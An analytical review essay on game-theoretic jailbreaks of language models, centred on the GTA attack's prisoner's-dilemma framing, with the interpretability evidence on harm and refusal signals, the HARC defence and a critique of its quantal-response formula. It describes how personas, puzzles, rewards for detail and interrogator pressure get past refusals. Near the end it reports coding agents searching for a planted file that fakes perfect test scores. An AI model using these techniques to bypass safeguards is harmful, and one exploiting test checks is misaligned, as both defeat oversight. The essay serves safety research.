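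Several of their results go against this. In one version of the attack, the model also had to recover a missing keyword. Removing that step raised the success rate from 75.33% to 88.00% on self-harm requests and from 42.00% to 64.67% on animal requests. Using a finer puzzle did not consistently help either. Hu and colleagues suggest that too much work can stop the model from completing the harmful task. That is plausible, but it would mean the success rate depends on the model's competence as well as its caution, and the formula describes only caution.

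They also argue that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are more vulnerable because they focus their reasoning on the puzzle. The attack succeeded between 89% and 92% of the time against three of the four reasoning models, about the same as against the four ordinary models (86% to 91%). It succeeded only 31.33% of the time against the fourth, OpenAI's o4-mini.

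Role-play alone also does not easily explain the results on self-harm requests, where the "Do Anything Now" persona succeeded 8.00% of the time, compared with 40.67% for the puzzle followed by a plain question. That persona is famous, however, and may by now trigger refusals.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tried to overload gpt-oss-20b by combining three familiar jailbreak elements, including an expert persona. One element alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm (14.3%), and all three together succeeded in five (71.4%). Shida et al. interpret this as evidence for both overload and mismatched generalisation, since safety training may have covered each element but not the combination. But the other two elements also succeeded in five categories without the persona, so adding it gave the model more to process without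 raising the success rate. Seven categories are too few to favour either explanation.

### Recognising harm and refusing

It is hard to tell from success rates whether a model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers with access to the model's internal states can look for evidence of which happened. At each token, the model's state is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Subtracting the average state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones gives a direction in that space.

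*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing one direction from chat models' activations largely disabled refusal, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal, which undercuts the natural reading of that direction as the model's sense of harm. They looked for a refusal signal at the formatting tokens after the user's instruction because deleting those tokens made models refuse far less often.

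Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their own finding. The states at the formatting tokens might still represent harm, and the model might misjudge that harm when it wrongly complies. The main evidence against this is their experiment in which the refusal signal changed the model's behaviour but generally not its stated judgement of harm. They also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between kinds of harm than the refusal direction does. A researcher measuring a game-framed attack would therefore need to choose the harmfulness direction carefully.

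Earlier work suggested that successful jailbreaks make a model less likely to recognise a request as harmful. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak on four models that are now old. The effective ones usually lowered the models' internal measure of harm, although more effective attacks did not clearly lower it further. By contrast, *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

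*HARC* (July 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results, because its measurements differ by type of attack. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the "Do Anything Now" persona left the harm signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal. An attack that rewrites the request did the opposite, and one that disguises the request as computer code suppressed both. During the first 32 tokens of the answer, the harm signal returned strongly for the persona and the rewriting attack, and more weakly for the code attack. The refusal signal also returned, but too late to stop the model, which had already begun to comply.

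Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) come closest to studying game framing in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four role-play prompts and divided each into a persona, a scenario and a closing set of instructions. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on models from three families. They also paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and form, so they could measure how far apart the model's states were for the two.

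Call the average difference between the twins r without the role-play and δ with it. The share of the original difference that survives is

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

The numerator is the dot product, which measures only movement along the original direction. If r is (2, 0) and δ is (1, 3), then ρ = 2/4 = 0.5, because half of the original difference is left and the 3 at right angles to it doesn't affect ρ.

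When role-play turned a refusal into some other response, ρ stayed high at the request but fell at the tokens just before the answer. In every comparison the researchers could make, ρ at those tokens was lower than in cases where the model still refused. When Chowdhury and colleagues reversed selected internal changes caused by the role-play, the models went back to refusing, which shows that these changes help cause the compliance. The results also count against the simplest version of the disguise idea, in which a story stops the model from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

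These results may not carry over to GTA. Kumar and Ahuja argue that different jailbreaks may succeed through different internal changes, and that even the same strategy may work differently for violence than for hacking. Their method looks for the fewest changes that make a model refuse a given successful jailbreak. On Llama-3.1-8B, it needed six changes on average. Earlier methods, which look for causes that hold across many prompts, often still failed after twenty.

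Ball and colleagues found more similarity between types of jailbreak. They computed the average internal change that each type causes and subtracted it while the model processed other types. On average, less than 14% of previously successful attacks still worked, whichever type the change came from. Subtracting a random change of the same size left 57% to 71% of them working. The method worked even between attacks based on competing objectives and attacks based on mismatched generalisation. Attacks that work for different reasons may therefore cause similar internal changes, which would make it harder to identify the reason from those changes.

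### Training a model to connect the two

If a model registers harm but does not refuse, a developer could try to train the two signals to rise together. HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a training method that does this. Let p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the model's state lines up with the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. On harmful requests, training minimises

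L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target level. Each term is zero once its signal reaches the target. If m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, and training pushes only the refusal signal upwards. On harmless requests, the loss penalises either signal for rising above zero.

The method applies the same losses to the first 32 tokens of the answer, to catch attacks that hide the harm until the model starts writing. Two more loss terms train the model to refuse explicitly and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

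Of the attacks in HARC's tests, DeepInception is the most like GTA. With the coupling, its success rate fell from 24.5% to 1% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.7% to 1% on Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary refusal training on the same data cut both figures to 9%, so the coupling accounts for only the remaining drop to 1%. On XSTest, a test of excessive caution, the coupled models refused fewer harmless requests than the originals, while the models given ordinary refusal training refused more.

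HARC barely reduced the code attack's success rate on Llama, from 35% to 29%. HARC strengthens an existing harm signal, and this attack leaves very little of that signal to strengthen. The researchers did not test attackers who know about the method, but they found that someone with access to the weights can undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

### What to look for during a game

The three disguise accounts and the flip conjecture lead to different expectations for a game-framed attack, though they overlap.

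| Explanation | Harm signal at the request | Refusal signal before the answer | What should alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation | Weak if the setting hides the harm, otherwise strong | Weak | Safety training on similar settings |
| Role-play | Strong | Weak | Removing the characters or the story |
| Distraction | Weaker as the workload grows | Weaker as the workload grows | The amount of work, with or without a story |
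| Template-over-safety flip | Strong | Weak | The size of the scenario's reward |

A weak harm signal would count against the flip conjecture, because a model can hardly weigh a reward against a harm it does not represent. A strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal would be less informative, because it is consistent with role-play, the flip and one form of mismatched generalisation. To tell these three explanations apart, a researcher would have to vary the story, the workload and the payoffs independently while measuring both signals.

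No published study appears to have done this for GTA or any other attack that uses payoffs. Researchers could do it on Llama-3.1-8B, which has public weights and against which GTA succeeded on 95.96% of AdvBench requests. *HARC*, Chowdhury and colleagues, and Kumar and Ahuja also studied this model, so much of the necessary groundwork exists.

### A disguise and an incentive together

Sun and colleagues can accept most of this evidence, because their conjecture does not require the incentive to act alone. A story might make an answer seem less harmful while the payoffs give the model a reason to provide it. To express this in their terms, let k be the share of the safety loss that still counts once the request is inside the story. The model then favours the risky answer when

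λ × scenario gain > k × safety loss

With a scenario gain of 4 and a safety loss of 6, as before, the model favours the risky answer only when the incentive and the disguise are combined. With the incentive alone (λ = 1, k = 1), it favours the safe answer, because 4 is less than 6. With a disguise that halves the loss and no incentive (λ = 0, k = 0.5), it still favours the safe answer, because 0 is less than 3. With both (λ = 1, k = 0.5), it favours the risky answer, because 4 is greater than 3.

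Chowdhury and colleagues found something similar in ordinary role-play, where a component that had little effect by itself could matter a great deal when combined with others. If the same is true of games, removing either the disguise or the incentive could make the success rate collapse, so it makes little sense to ask which one is the real cause.

In the formula, however, a disguise without an incentive cannot make the model prefer the risky answer, however small k becomes, as long as some of the safety loss remains. Yet Ntais's stories succeeded 81% of the time with no payoffs. To explain this, the scenario's reward would have to include things like following instructions or writing a convincing scene. The conjecture would then cover almost any role-play jailbreak, and game theory would have no special role. If the reward means the payoffs in the game, the conjecture is more distinctive,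 but it needs evidence that changing the payoffs changes what the model discloses.

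## Whether the quantal-response model explains the behaviour

The flip condition determines which of two answers a model favours, but not how often it gives each one. Sun and colleagues model those frequencies with quantal response, an economic model in which players are more likely to choose better options but never certain to. It has a good record of fitting how people play games in laboratories, but a good fit means little for GTA because the formula can match almost any behaviour unless researchers fix the payoffs in advance.

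### Choosing with noise

The idea comes from experiments on perception, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, recount. People asked which of two lights is brighter seldom make mistakes when the difference is large, but do little better than guessing when it is tiny. Psychologists modelled this by adding a random error to the brightness of each light and assuming that people pick the higher total. Economists later did the same with payoffs. If the errors are independent and follow what statisticians call an extreme-value distribution, the probability of choosing option y is

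P(y) = exp(β·U(y)) / Σ exp(β·U(y′))

Here U(y) is the payoff from y, and the sum runs over all the options. The precision β sets how strongly the choice depends on payoffs. When β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. Economists call this the logit form. Many write λ for precision, but in GTA's formula λ is the scenario weight.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended the idea to several players. In a game, the payoff from each option depends on what the others do, so a player who makes errors must also allow for everyone else's. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities in which each player's probabilities follow the formula, given those of the others. In the logit form, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero.

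The disclosure game shows the difference between a quantal response and an equilibrium. With a safety loss of 6, a scenario weight of 2 and β = 1, disclosing is worth 2(4 − p) − 6 = 2 − 2p more to player 1 than silence, where p is the probability that player 2 discloses. Player 1's quantal response is to disclose 88% of the time if player 2 is certain to stay silent (p = 0) and 50% of the time if player 2 is certain to disclose (p = 1). In equilibrium both players disclose about 66% of the time, which is the only probability that is a quantal response to the same probability from the other player.

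GTA uses only the individual response from the quantal-response model. Sun and colleagues cite McKelvey and Palfrey, but GTA's formula does not require the attacker and the target, or the two prisoners, to adjust to each other. Laboratory evidence about the equilibrium therefore applies only partly to GTA.

### From payoffs to probabilities

Dividing the probability of a risky answer by the probability of a safe one cancels the sum in the formula. Taking logarithms then gives

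log[P(risky) / P(safe)] = β·(λ × scenario gain − safety loss)

The left side is the log-odds of the risky answer, and the bracketed term on the right is the flip condition. With β = 2, a safety loss of 3 and only these two answers available, the probabilities are as follows.

| λ × scenario gain | Log-odds | Probability of the risky answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | about 0.2% |
| 2 | −2 | about 12% |
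| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | about 88% |

The model's more likely answer switches from safe to risky at a weighted gain of 3, where the gain equals the loss. But at a weighted gain of 2 the model still gives the risky answer about one time in eight, so an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need to reach the switch.

Precision (β) determines how abruptly the risky answer becomes more likely as the gain rises. With β = 0.5, the same four gains produce the risky answer 18%, 38%, 50% and 62% of the time. With β = 10, the model goes from almost never giving it at a gain of 2 to almost always giving it at a gain of 4.

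### Why a perfect fit proves little

Suppose a model gives the risky answer 88% of the time. The log-odds of that answer are 2, so the precision β times the difference in utility must be 2. A precision of 2 with a difference of 1 satisfies this, and so does a precision of 0.5 with a difference of 4.

Fixing β does little to show how strongly the model prefers safety. The replies would look the same whether the weighted gain is 101 and the safety loss 100, or the gain is 1 and the loss 0, because the difference is 1 in both cases. In the first case the model has a strong preference for safety that the game only just outweighs, and in the second it has no such preference.

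The problem extends to any set of probabilities, as long as none of them is zero. Pick any β and define the utility of each answer as

U(y) = log P(y) / β

If U(y) is set to log P(y)/β, then exp(β·U(y)) equals P(y), and the formula returns the probabilities that went into it. A model that mostly complied when a prompt had an even number of words, and mostly refused otherwise, would fit perfectly. Economists call this a failure of identification, since the data do not determine a unique set of utilities. The formula on its own also predicts nothing, because no pattern of replies could contradict it.

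Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the inverse formula themselves and calling the logit form "an interpretive reparameterization" of the model's behaviour. They expect the explanation to come from the two terms they add for safety and the scenario.

Those terms do little to restrict behaviour in the general version of the theory, because the scenario's reward can be any bounded function of the conversation and the answer. It can therefore account for whatever the safety term leaves unexplained. The reward restricts behaviour only when its values are specified, as in the disclosure game, where more detail must earn more points. But Sun and colleagues do not fit the formula to data using those values or estimate β for any model.

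Comparing replies with and without the game does not solve the problem either. Suppose a model gives the risky answer 0.2% of the time when asked directly and 88% of the time in the game, so the log-odds rise from −6 to 2. With β = 2, a weighted gain of 4 explains the change if the safety loss stays at 3. If the story also halves the safety loss to 1.5, a weighted gain of 2.5 explains it too. The two percentages are therefore not enough to determine whether the game only adds an incentive or also disguises the request.

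In the GTA paper, Sun and colleagues ran the attack on GPT-4o-mini with 50 harmful requests, varying the temperature, which controls how random the model's sampling is, and a second sampling setting. The attack succeeded on every request at every setting. This shows that the attack is robust to these settings, but we can't use the result to estimate the precision, β, because any sufficiently high log-odds would produce the same success rate.

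### The same problem in economics

Economists argued about a related problem two decades earlier. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2003), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that the equilibrium can match any behaviour in any finite game, as long as every move has some chance of occurring. Their proof takes the payoffs as given but does not specify the distribution of the errors.

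Errors that average zero can still lead a player to pick the worse option most of the time. Suppose, in an example like those Goeree and colleagues use, that option A pays 1 and option B pays 2. B has no error, while A has an error of +2 nine times out of ten and −18 the rest of the time. A's payoff plus its error then exceeds B's 90% of the time, so the player usually picks A.

In GTA, the logit form fixes the error distribution, but the language model's utilities are unknown. Haile and colleagues also mention this case, and credit the economist Steven Berry with the result that, for any given error distribution, some set of utilities will reproduce any choice probabilities.

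This matters less in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs. When the payoffs are known, the logit form can be very restrictive, because a single number, β, has to account for all of a player's choice probabilities. GTA lacks this restriction because an attacker can write points into a prompt but cannot set the value of safety to the model, or guarantee that a point in the story is worth anything to it.

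Haile and colleagues did not conclude that quantal response was wrong. Their complaint was that economists had treated a close fit in a single game as strong evidence for it. Responding to an early draft, Goeree and colleagues proposed four conditions that would make the theory testable:

- Every option has some chance of being the player's choice.
- The probabilities change smoothly as the payoffs change.
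- Raising the payoff of one option, with the others held constant, makes that option more likely.
- An option with a higher payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff.

Goeree and colleagues applied these conditions to a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. With one set of prizes, only about 17% of the possible combinations of probabilities satisfied the conditions. The conditions also imply that a player will choose an option more often when its prize rises, whereas in the game's Nash equilibrium that player's probabilities would not change. Experiments could have contradicted this prediction, but laboratory subjects do respond to their own prizes.

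In a later version of their paper, Haile and colleagues add that comparing games requires the further assumption that the errors stay the same when the payoffs change.

The fourth condition is hard to apply to GTA because no one can directly observe whether the safe or the risky answer has the higher utility. The third is more promising because a researcher can raise the points for disclosure and check whether the model discloses more, without knowing the utility of safety.

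### What the formula leaves out

In the logit formula, one answer is more likely than another only if its utility is higher. But a language model's initial training on ordinary text already makes some continuations far more likely than others, regardless of utility. Later training often preserves some of these differences. For example, InstructGPT was trained with a penalty that kept it close to its original probabilities.

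Let π₀(y) be the probability of an answer under the original model, π(y) its probability after training, and r(y) its reward. Training of this kind aims to maximise

Σ π(y)·r(y) − τ·Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and τ is the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

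π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into τ·log Z − τ·KL(π‖π*). Only the KL term depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

If β = 1/τ, this is the quantal-response formula with one extra factor, the base probability π₀(y). The factor cancels only when the original model gives every answer the same probability. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) covers that special case. It shows that, for a single agent, quantal response reduces to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random.

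With the base probabilities included, the log-odds become

log[π₀(risky) / π₀(safe)] + β·[r(risky) − r(safe)]

Suppose again that β is 2 and the safety loss is 3, and that the prompt offers no points. If both answers are equally likely under the original model, the log-odds are −6 and the risky answer appears about 0.2% of the time. Now suppose the request appears in a crime story that leads naturally to a confession, and that this makes the risky answer 3,000 times as likely as the safe one under the original model. The first term rises from 0 to about 8, and the log-odds rise to about 2. The model now gives the risky answer about 88% of the time, although no reward has changed.

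A factor of 3,000 is plausible. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences at each token can multiply into a very large ratio.

The original formula would fit again if the base probability were counted as part of the utility. The scenario's "reward" would then include how naturally an answer continues the story, which restates the role-play explanation.

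Training may stop well short of the optimum, and developers also teach refusals through supervised fine-tuning, which has a different objective. The derivation shows that GTA's formula omits a term that could be large, but it does not show how large that term is for any real model.

Another problem is that the flip conjecture compares one safe answer with one risky answer, while a success rate covers every possible wording of both. In the logit formula, the number of wordings affects the result. If one refusal and one disclosure have the same utility, each has a probability of 50%. Adding a second wording of the refusal with the same utility gives each of the three texts a probability of one third, which raises the chance of a refusal to 67%. Haile and colleagues point to an old concern of this kind, that logit models assume independent errors even for options that are nearly the same.

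This could produce an apparent flip. With β = 2, a weighted gain of 2 and a safety loss of 3, each safe text is about seven times as likely as each risky one. But a detailed answer can be worded in more ways than a short refusal. If there are 100 risky texts for every safe one, the model still gives a risky answer 93% of the time. Including base probabilities reduces this problem, because different wordings then share the original model's probability for that kind of answer.

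### Tests on language models

Some experiments do support quantal response. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, gave language models a guessing task with boxes and balls. A logistic curve, which the logit formula predicts for two options, closely fitted the models' choices, and the choices became more random at higher temperatures. This is better evidence than a fit with free utilities, because the theory specified the value of a right or wrong guess in advance. But Huang and colleagues treat the formula as an "as-if" description and write that language models "do not possess stable, agent-specific utilities". Their result does not justify inferring a preference for safety from a model's replies.

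Foster (2026) ran a tougher test in *Do Language Models Mix?*, using another version of matching pennies. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row earns k times a base prize for Top and Left, twice the base prize for Bottom and Right, and the base prize for any other outcome. Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8 and the base prize to $10, $100 or $1,000, though no one paid the models. The six models included Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

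Raising k made the models choose Top more often, as Goeree and colleagues would expect. When the models reasoned before answering, all six chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies at k = 8, compared with 96% of the people in an earlier experiment. In the Nash equilibrium, Row would choose Top half the time whatever the value of k. Language models can evidently respond to the relative size of the prizes in a prompt.

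If β stays fixed, the quantal-response model predicts that raising all the prizes together makes Row more likely to choose the option with the higher expected value. Take k = 4 and suppose that Row expects Column to choose each side half the time. With a base prize of $10, Top is worth $25 on average and Bottom $15. If β is 0.1 per dollar, Row chooses Top 73% of the time. With a base prize of $100, the difference is $100, and Row chooses Top more than 99.9% of the time. In Foster's experiment, a tenfold rise in the base prize changed each model's average share by at most 4.4 percentage points.

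The comparison is an imperfect test of the logit formula, because many of the choices were already so lopsided that they could shift little further, and imaginary dollars may not affect choices as real ones do. But the changes in individual cases did not follow the formula either. When Gemma 4 answered without reasoning as Column at k = 8, it chose Left 20.8% of the time with a base prize of $10, 39.8% with $100 and 24.8% with $1,000. With a fixed β and unchanged expectations about the opponent, the share should only rise or only fall as the prize grows.

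Goeree and colleagues describe an alternative that handles scale better, a power rule in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its payoff raised to some power. With a power of 2, payoffs of 25 and 15 give the better option a probability of 625 / (625 + 225), or 74%. Payoffs of 250 and 150 give the same probability because only their ratio matters.

The choice between the two rules matters for GTA. In its additive formula, multiplying all the points in the disclosure game by ten has the same effect as multiplying the scenario weight by ten, which could easily cause a flip. If models respond only to the ratios between the points, this scaling would have no effect.

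The order of the options also affected the models' choices, especially when the prizes favoured neither option. At k = 2, Top and Bottom are worth the same to Row if Column is equally likely to choose either side. With reasoning on, every model picked whichever option came first in the prompt in more than 96% of its replies at this value of k. The four conditions imply that options with equal payoffs are chosen with equal probability. The overall shares were close to 50%, but only because Foster had listed each option first half the time.

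When the models answered without reasoning, such effects also appeared in cases where the prizes differed. Gemma 4 picked the first option in 78.4% of its replies overall, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose an option 48 percentage points more often when its label was Z than when it was W. A formula based on payoffs alone cannot represent such habits, but one that includes a base probability could.

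*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects of scale in a setting closer to GTA's. Five commercial models played 10,000 ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, framed as a criminal interrogation. Multiplying all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect depended strongly on the language of the prompt. In games where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative.

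These results conflict with the simple idea that models respond only to ratios, and they do not clearly support the logit formula either. The formula can fit opposite trends if the models have different utilities, but unless someone measures those utilities separately, it could fit any result in the same way.

### What a fitted precision measures

Even when researchers estimate precision, it is unclear what the estimate describes. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fitted a version of quantal response to 22 models in 13 games. They warn that precision "can be context- and scale-dependent" and base their main comparisons on a separate measure of how many steps ahead a model reasons about its opponent.

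Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, give two reasons to interpret the quantal-response model's precision parameter cautiously. First, its value depends on the unit of payoff. A precision of 0.1 with payoffs in dollars becomes 0.001 with payoffs in cents, and points in a story have no natural unit. Second, its value depends on the sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature T divides the language model's internal score for each token by T before converting the scores into probabilities. If the language model makes its choice in a single token, and the scores are b times the payoffs, the observed precision is b/T. Halving the temperature then doubles the precision without any change to the language model.

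An error in the same study shows that a fitted precision can look plausible even when most of the data behind it are invalid. The original version reported a precision of 1.10 for Kimi K2 in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later discovered that 1,498 of the model's 1,920 replies were empty, usually because it had used up its token allowance on hidden reasoning, and that their software had recorded each empty reply as a defection. They withdrew the estimate in the corrected version.

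Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested prediction in a bluffing game. Each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides when to challenge the opponent's claim. A single bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as every version of quantal response equilibrium they tried. On this evidence, the payoff formula did not improve predictions beyond knowing how often the model usually bluffs. The result is not decisive against quantal response, because they disclose that they estimated precision using different payoffs from those in the game the models played.

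Their experiment on wording bears most directly on GTA. They described the bluffing game as a story about claims and challenges, as a formal mechanism, and as a bare list of payoffs, keeping its rules and payoffs the same. They then measured how often each model bluffed when its secret number was 3 or lower.

| Description | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Formal | 0.67 | 0.59 |
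| Minimal | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Removing the story raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate about eightfold and left Claude Haiku's almost unchanged. So a change of wording can greatly alter one model's behaviour even when the incentives stay the same. The story itself may not be the cause, because only the story version used the word "bluff" and gave an example of one, and the other two versions displayed the range of allowed claims more prominently. Each figure also comes from only ten games, with around 100 relevant moves.

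Quantal response can describe GPT-4o-mini's change as a shift in utilities, base probabilities or precision. Lower precision makes choices more random, which could increase bluffing because a player with a low number has only one honest claim and several possible bluffs. A model choosing completely at random among the allowed claims would bluff about 79% of the time. The bluffing rates alone therefore do not show whether the new wording made the model more inclined to bluff or made its choices more random.

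### What would make GTA's version testable

A researcher can test GTA's formula by keeping the story fixed and changing only the points. If the formula is right, the log-odds of a risky answer should follow a straight line as the scenario gain rises. Suppose a gain of 2 points produces risky answers 12% of the time and a gain of 3 points 50%. The log-odds are −2 and 0, so they rise by 2 per point, and a gain of 4 should give 88%. A result of 55% would count against the formula.

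The researcher could not estimate β, λ and the safety loss separately from such data, but would not need to, because the line crosses zero at the flip. In this example, that happens at a gain of 3 points. Jaipersaud and Creager tested a similar formula in their study of assigned goals, but no one appears to have done the equivalent for GTA.

The straight line depends on the logit form, but Haile and colleagues describe a test that works for any distribution of errors. To apply it here, an experimenter would sort the replies into silence, partial disclosure and full disclosure, then raise the points most for full disclosure, less for partial disclosure and not at all for silence. Under quantal response, neither the share of full disclosures nor the combined share of full and partial disclosures should fall, whatever safety is worth to the language model. An increase in partial answers at the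 expense of full ones would be evidence against quantal response.

Both tests assume that the new point values change only the reward. That may be false, because a bigger reward for confessing may also make a confession a more natural continuation of the story. A researcher could check this on a model whose weights and base version are public, such as Llama-3.1-8B, by measuring how the base model's probabilities for the same answers change with the point values.

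The published success rates are poorly suited to either test because they combine up to five rounds of conversation, and many are too close to 100% to estimate the log-odds accurately. A researcher would need many first replies to each prompt at a fixed temperature, using requests that the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) has a suitable design, although it studies economic games, not jailbreaks. For each game, the study ran 100 scenarios ten times each and another 400 once. The repeats show how much a model's choices vary when the scenario stays the same, which helps to estimate precision and the lapse rate alongside preferences. The single runs cover a wider range of payoffs.

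The formula would also have to predict new replies better than a simple benchmark, as in the bluffing study. For GTA, the benchmark could be each request's average compliance rate within the same story, regardless of the points. If that average predicted the replies just as well, there would be no reason to include the payoffs.

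## Whether the payoffs themselves matter

Rewarding silence instead of disclosure should weaken GTA if the attack works by offering an incentive, but should make little difference if the game is only a disguise. No one appears to have published that test. However, Sun and colleagues removed and replaced parts of their attack, and other researchers have varied the payoffs and wording of games that involve no jailbreak. Their results suggest that payoffs in a prompt can sway some models, but that GTA's game may add to the attack's success mainly through its instructions to give more detail.

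### What the game adds to role-play

Sun and colleagues tested their attack on GPT-4o-mini, adding to it in stages, with 50 requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o judged each answer under two sets of instructions, and only the top mark counted as a success. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the sample size. The first row comes from the paper's main comparison, which used the same 50 requests.

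| Attack on GPT-4o-mini | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 4% (1–13%) | 4% (1–13%) |
| Role-play | 60% (46–72%) | 54% (40–67%) |
| Role-play and game | 84% (71–92%) | 80% (67–89%) |
| Role-play, game and attacker agent | 100% (93–100%) | 100% (93–100%) |

The game prompt's success rate was 24 points higher than the role-play prompt's under the first judge and 26 points higher under the second. If we treat the two sets of 50 attempts as independent, the true difference under the first judge could be from about 7 to 41 points. So the game prompt probably works better, but we can't say by how much.

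Sun and colleagues call the game "the main source of improvement", but that is true only if role-play is the baseline. Under the first judge, role-play added 56 points over a direct request, the game then added 24, and the attacker agent added 16. A part added later has less room to improve the result, but these figures don't justify ranking the game above role-play.

The prompts being compared also differ in several ways. A prompt with a game is longer, includes a bad outcome for characters who stay silent, and contains an explicit statement that more detail is better. Each of these differences could raise the success rate even if the model doesn't weigh the payoffs.

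The reward for detail is the most worrying of the three because detail is also one of the judges' criteria. An attack can fail because the model refuses or because its answer is too vague. Under the full attack, GPT-4o-mini's answers failed both judges on 9 of the 520 AdvBench requests, and none of the 9 was a refusal. On StrongREJECT, a harder set of 313 requests, 17 of its 19 failures were vague answers. Sun and colleagues do not say how many of the 20 failures under role-play alone were refusals and how many were vague answers. If most were vague, the game mainly made vague answers detailed, and a plain request for more detail might have had the same effect.

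Claude 3.5 would have been a more informative target because it refused 128 of the 129 AdvBench requests on which both judges scored the full attack as a failure. An ablation on that model could test the flip conjecture by showing whether adding the game turns refusals into answers.

The last row of the table does not isolate the effect of the payoffs either. Some of the attacker agent's strategies change the incentives, for example by offering leniency. Another has the interrogator claim that the other prisoner has already talked. In the disclosure game, that claim should make disclosure slightly less attractive, because disclosing gains 4 points over silence if the other prisoner stays silent but only 3 if the other discloses. If this strategy works, it probably does so by pressuring the model rather than through the payoffs.

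### Other games and other stories

All of GTA's games reward detail, which suggests that this reward makes the attack succeed and the strategic structure is incidental. Two further games, which Sun and colleagues ran without the attacker agent, support this inference. The Dollar Auction succeeded on 100% of requests under the first judge and 98% under the second, and the Keynesian beauty contest succeeded on 94% and 90%.

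The original games pose very different strategic problems, but GTA's versions keep little of them. In both, a player does well simply by writing more.

The Prisoner's Dilemma without the agent reached only 84% and 80%. All three games were probably tested on the same model with the same 50 requests. If so, the Dollar Auction led by 8 requests under the first judge, which would rarely happen by chance (p ≈ 0.006), while the beauty contest's lead of 5 requests could easily be chance. The two games that openly score detail therefore did at least as well as the one that builds the reward into a payoff table.

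This is still weak evidence that the reward causes the success, because the games have other things in common. Each makes the harmful request the subject of a contest between characters, and each describes what a good answer looks like. Finding out which shared feature matters would require removing them one at a time, but all of GTA's games reward detail.

Sun and colleagues also report that stronger jailbreaks usually score higher within the scenario. But the measure of jailbreak strength and the scenario score both depend on how detailed the answer is, so they would rise together even if the points had no effect on the model.

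Their other variation kept the payoffs and changed the story. They had Claude 3.5 rewrite the scenario around the same rules, using five themes from a collection of writing prompts, including a modern Roman Empire and a meal with the Devil. Against GPT-4o-mini, the rewritten versions succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests under the first judge and 86% to 98% under the second, compared with 100% for the original.

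The attack evidently doesn't need the story of the prisoner's dilemma, so the model is less likely to be merely repeating the textbook lesson that a rational prisoner confesses, although it might still recognise the game in a new setting. The small drop in most versions must come from the story, the wording or chance, since the payoffs were the same.

The original's score of 100% matches the attack with the agent, not the 84% without it, so the agent was probably used in these runs too. It may have made weaker stories succeed that would have failed on their own. The result also does not favour the incentive over the disguise, because many different stories should work under either explanation.

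### Games, rewards and instructions

The instructions that usually come with a game may matter more than the game or its payoffs. Mouzouni (2026), in *Invitations to Search*, tested this by changing one sentence at a time in the system prompts of coding agents. Every prompt told the agent to respect all rules and access policies. The agent had to write a short function that passed a set of tests, but Mouzouni had planted a hidden file that made the test program report a perfect score without running any test.

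Mouzouni flagged a trial when one of the agent's commands contained a keyword that, in practice, named the planted file. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

| What the added sentence did | Flagged trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0 of 150 |
| Described a puzzle with hidden clues | 59 of 150 (39%) |
| Described a capture-the-flag contest | 51 of 150 (34%) |
| Told the agent to check for hidden files, with no game | 20 of 100 (20%) |
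| Described a coding competition | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Promised a bonus, threatened dismissal or announced a leaderboard | 0 of 50 for each |

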